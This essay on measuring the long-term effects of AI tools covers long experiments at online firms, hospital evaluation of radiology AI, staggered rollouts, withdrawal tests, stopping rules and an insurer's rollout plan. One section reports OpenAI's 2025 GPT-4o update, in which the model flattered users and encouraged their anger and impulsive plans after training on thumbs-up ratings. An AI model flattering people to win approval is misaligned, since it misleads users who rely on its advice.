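Online companies run thousands of short experiments a year and have checked some of them against longer ones. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collected the views of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most thought an early benefit rarely turns into a later harm. At Netflix, for example, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of 200 experiments.

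That is reassuring, but two months is still short, and companies usually end experiments that are going badly, so they have less evidence about harmful changes. The experts also named exceptions. In one, Facebook removed some of its quality filters for a random group of users, who were more active than other users after a month but less active after two years. The experts considered short-term results a weaker guide for new products and radical changes, and many AI tools are one or the other for the organizations that adopt them.

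Google faced a problem much like measuring lost skill. Showing people more poor advertisements brings more clicks immediately, but people gradually learn to ignore advertisements. During an experiment, the extra clicks can hide this learning. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe how Google separated the two effects. It showed two groups different advertisements, usually for about three months, and then showed both groups the same ones. Any remaining difference in their behaviour came from what they had learned earlier.

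With this method, Google had to wait until the end for a result, so each day it also showed the new advertisements to a fresh random sample of people, for that day only. These people saw the same advertisements that day as the long-term group and differed only in what they were used to. Comparing the two groups showed that people's willingness to click changed quickly at first and then levelled off. Because of this work, Google cut the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, although a short experiment might have favoured showing more. *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), the full paper, found that the quality of the advertisements people had already seen determined whether they learned to ignore advertisements or pay attention to them.

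Even three months can be too short. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that kept almost 35 million listeners of the music service Pandora in fixed groups for 21 months. According to Sigerson and colleagues, some effects were more than twice as large after a year as after two months.

An office can use Google's method by having everyone work without AI on the same day. If people who have used the tool for a year then do worse than people who have never had it, their past use is the likely reason, provided the two groups did equally well before the rollout.

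### An update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that led GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, to flatter users and encourage their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review. Automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured flattery. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the favourable results.

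OpenAI finished the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

Users' approval was a poor indicator because flattery can raise it directly. OpenAI had also started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the model, which probably made the problem worse. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. OpenAI has since promised to block releases when testers have serious doubts, even if the measurements look good.

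OpenAI noticed the problem quickly in part because 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. An insurer with 400 users could take months to notice a similar change. Three days was also too short for OpenAI to learn how a year of flattery would affect someone who relied on ChatGPT for personal advice.

### How hospitals evaluate AI tools

An accuracy score can be a misleading early indicator too. *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) is based on 11 months of observing managers at a large US hospital as they evaluated five AI tools for radiology. All five tools had high accuracy scores, but none met expectations when the hospital tried them.

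*The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2023) describes a breast cancer tool that outperformed every radiologist in a test. The scores depended on what the developers had counted as the right answer, which was the judgement of a panel of radiologists who had looked at a single mammogram for each case. In practice, radiologists compare several images, consider the patient's history and, where possible, check their judgement against a biopsy. The managers decided to develop a new tool trained on better answers.

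A company that buys a hiring tool should similarly ask whether a "good candidate" in the training data was someone who did the job well for years or someone who passed the interviews. In the second case, the accuracy score measures only how well the tool predicts who will pass the interviews.

Hospitals can also introduce a tool in stages. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a model at the Montreal Heart Institute that estimates how well a patient's heart pumps. The model first ran in silent mode, meaning it processed real cases but doctors did not use the results. The hospital then showed doctors the results and later moved to monitored use. The platform records doctors' feedback along with the model version.

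Silent mode is a good way to find a model's errors before they affect patients, and the hospital can measure its doctors' unassisted performance at the same time. Silent mode cannot show whether doctors will come to rely on the tool, because they are not using it yet.

Monitoring after introduction is less common. According to *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026), the Mayo Clinic has put 17 of its own algorithms into radiology practice since 2019 but has only recently increased its monitoring of them. Ten of the people interviewed for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* were not monitoring AI at all, mainly because many of their projects were still at an early stage. A fairly common method was to compare the AI's results with radiologists' reports. That works less well once radiologists see the AI's result before writing the report, since they may repeat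 its mistakes.

### Four ways to compare

| Design | What it can detect | What it costs | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random holdout group | Gradual changes in quality, speed or skill | The tool's benefit for that group | People may use AI secretly |
| Staggered entry | When a harm begins, and whether later teams suffer it too | A slower rollout | Eventually every team has the tool |
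| Withdrawal test | Lost skill and dependence | Slower or worse work during the test | Does not reveal errors that people make with the tool |
| Long follow-up of the first users | Harms that take years | Record-keeping, and tracing people who leave | Nobody to compare with, unless others start later |

Facebook has used a holdout group for years to measure the combined effect of many changes. Collis used it in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* to study how seeing no advertisements affects people. An organization should usually hold out whole teams, because colleagues who share work would also share the AI's output. If the vendor updates the tool, the comparison will measure the combined effect of all its versions.

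In *staggered entry*, which medical researchers call a stepped-wedge design, teams start using the tool at different times in a random order. Otherwise, eager teams would go first, and the results of their enthusiasm could be mistaken for an effect of the tool.

Suppose a tool harms people after 18 months of use, and 400 people in 20 equal teams could start using it. If they all start together, all 400 are harmed at month 18. If four teams start each quarter, only the first 80 people are harmed at month 18. If the organization recognizes the harm three months later, another 80 have just reached 18 months of use, but the remaining 240 can still stop in time.

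A one-day withdrawal test shows how people would cope with a sudden outage, but it may exaggerate the loss of skill because people also need time to adjust to working without AI. A few teams could go without it for a whole week. If their performance returns to normal within a few days, the initial drop came mostly from a broken habit rather than lost skill. A much longer withdrawal, like the one Pedersen and colleagues studied at three Norwegian clinics, is better for finding a lasting loss but could miss a brief one. Where a worse result could hurt someone, as in medicine, staff can take the test on old cases instead.

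### Lost benefits and secret use

A common objection to holding people back is that they lose the tool's benefits. In the example above, staggered entry would give the organization 2,400 person-months of use in the first year instead of 4,800, and it would lose a sixth of its total use over three years.

That is a drawback if the tool turns out to be good. But few organizations can train 400 people at once, and those that must introduce the tool gradually anyway can randomize the order at almost no extra cost. The objection is much stronger against a long holdout when good evidence already shows that a tool saves lives. A hospital should then probably give everyone the tool and rely on withdrawal tests with old cases.

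Staff may also use AI when they are not supposed to. Suppose 90% of people in the teams with the tool use it, and 30% of the holdout group secretly use a similar tool. If AI raises a person's error rate by 5 percentage points, the groups will differ by only 3 points. The organization would need almost three times as many cases to detect that difference as to detect one of 5 points.

Removing the rule-breakers would make the comparison less fair, because people who use AI secretly may differ from those who don't. It is better to compare the groups as assigned, ask about AI use anonymously, and adjust for the overlap. Dividing the 3 points by the 60-percentage-point difference in use recovers the original 5, as long as the secretly used tools have similar effects.

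An employer can partly avoid the refusals that undermined METR's experiment if it assigns whole teams and uses its system to select the cases. METR also found its records of working time unreliable when developers ran several AI agents at once, so completed work and errors may be safer measures than hours.

A holdout team also needs targets it can meet without the tool. INSEAD Knowledge points out that people will rely on AI if their employer measures only speed and output.

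### Deciding in advance when to stop

An organization should write its stopping rules before the rollout, when nobody has a result to defend. Each rule should name the measure, the threshold, the dates of the checks, and the person who must act. Fixing the dates also limits the false alarms that come from checking repeatedly.

The threshold should depend on the action it triggers. Fairly weak evidence is enough to delay the next four teams by three months, because the delay does little harm. Withdrawing a tool from 400 people is disruptive and needs stronger evidence, unless the possible harm is severe.

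The rules should also require the rollout to pause if nobody has done the audit by the agreed date, and to stay paused until it is done. Otherwise, a busy department could skip the audit and keep expanding. Experienced staff may also notice a problem that no measure captures, as OpenAI's testers did, so a few named people should be able to pause the rollout and ask for an investigation.

### Paying for a way back

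Stopping the use of an AI tool helps only if the organization can still do the work without it. Smith School of Business' *With AI, It's Still a Buyer Beware World* mentions at least one organization where senior managers credited an AI tool with good results and made staff redundant. By the time such an organization discovers what it has lost, recovery may be very expensive or impossible.

Suppose an office has a 10% chance of having to give up its tool within three years. Leaving would cost 2 million without preparation and 500,000 with it. That chance alone justifies spending up to 10% of the difference, or 150,000, on preparation. Spending more may be justified, because a vendor has less power to raise prices when its customer can leave.

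The money could pay for:

- **Retained manual skill.** Some people regularly do the whole job without AI, including the difficult cases. In Lambiotte's model, these were the people who could bring others back.
- **Exportable data.** The office needs its cases, instructions and corrections in a form that another system can read. It should test this by loading a sample into one.
- **A second supplier.** Sending a small share of the work to another vendor keeps the connection working, and disagreements between the two tools can reveal errors. This gives little protection if both vendors rent the same underlying model.
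- **A rehearsed shutdown.** Staff switch the tool off on an ordinary working day and find out what else stops.

OpenAI could undo its update within days because it still had the old model and controlled which version ran. Its customers could not have done that themselves, so an organization should ask its vendor how long old versions will remain available.

Switching a tool off does not correct the decisions it has already influenced. The office also needs a record of which cases involved AI, and which version, so that it can find and reopen those cases.

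### A plan for 400 claims handlers

Suppose an insurer with 400 claims handlers, in 20 teams of 20, wants an AI tool that summarizes claims and recommends a decision. For three months before the rollout, it measures how everyone works without the tool. It then draws lots to decide the order in which teams start. Four teams start each quarter, the first four at month 0 and the last four at month 12. Nobody uses AI on one working day a month, so the insurer loses about 5% of the tool's benefit.

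On that day, the computer assigns claims at random so that handlers can't save the hard ones for later. Auditors then decide again two of each handler's claims from that day and two from an ordinary day, without knowing who handled them. At 15 minutes each, these 1,600 claims a month would keep two or three auditors busy.

The figures below are illustrative, and all windows run from the day the first teams start:

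| Expected harm | Latency | Early indicator | Window | Threshold | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handlers lose skill | 6–24 months | Errors on AI-free days | 36 months | Early teams make errors on 3 percentage points more claims than teams without the tool | Pause the rollout and retrain |
| Handlers miss what a summary leaves out | 3–12 months | Practice claims with a detail removed from the summary | 24 months | Handlers catch 10 points fewer than in their first month | Require full reading of costly claims |
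| The tool causes wrong refusals | None, but appeals take 6–12 months | Audit of claims from ordinary days | 24 months | Errors 3 points above the level before the rollout | Stop using AI for that type of claim and reopen past cases |
| New handlers never learn to work alone | 12–36 months | Unassisted test after six months in the job | Until the first recruits trained with AI should work alone | Average score 10% below earlier recruits | Train recruits without AI at first |
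| An update changes decisions | Any time | 200 old claims, run every week | As long as the tool is in use | More changes than repeated runs of the old version produce | Return to the old version or work by hand |
| Leaving becomes too expensive | Contract renewal | Yearly trial transfer to the second supplier | Until the contract ends | Transfer would take over three months | Fix the transfer before renewing |

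The skill threshold needs a check for how often chance could trigger it falsely or hide a real decline. Over six months, auditors examine 960 claims from AI-free days for the first four teams and 960 for the last four, which have not started using the tool. If both groups have a true error rate of 10%, the first teams will appear at least 3 points worse, and so cross the threshold, about 1.4% of the time. If the first teams' true rate has risen to 14%, the chance of crossing it is about 75%. If their rate has risen only to 12%, the chance is about 24%.

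Those figures assume that every claim is independent, but one weak team could trigger the rule. Before retraining anyone, the insurer should check whether most of the early teams have gotten worse and whether the gap existed before the rollout.

After month 12, every team has the tool, but the first teams have used it for a year longer than the last. A loss of skill that begins after 18 months of use would show as a gap between them from month 18 to month 30. Then the last teams would start to lose the skill too, and the gap would close even though everyone was worse off. So the insurer also has to compare each team with its own record from before the rollout. It should occasionally give the auditors old claims with settled answers to check whether they are losing the same skill.

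The AI-free days will preserve some of the handlers' skill as well as measure it. If the insurer drops those days because the results look good, that skill could decline.

This plan would probably miss a loss of skill at handling rare disasters. Suppose one claim in 2,000 comes from a major flood. Of the 9,600 claims from AI-free days that auditors check each year, about five would be flood claims, too few to notice a change. Ten years later, a flood could disable the AI system and bring in thousands of claims at once, after most of the people who handled the last flood had retired. A yearly exercise with old flood claims would help, but it would prepare handlers only for the kinds of disaster that someone had thought to include.
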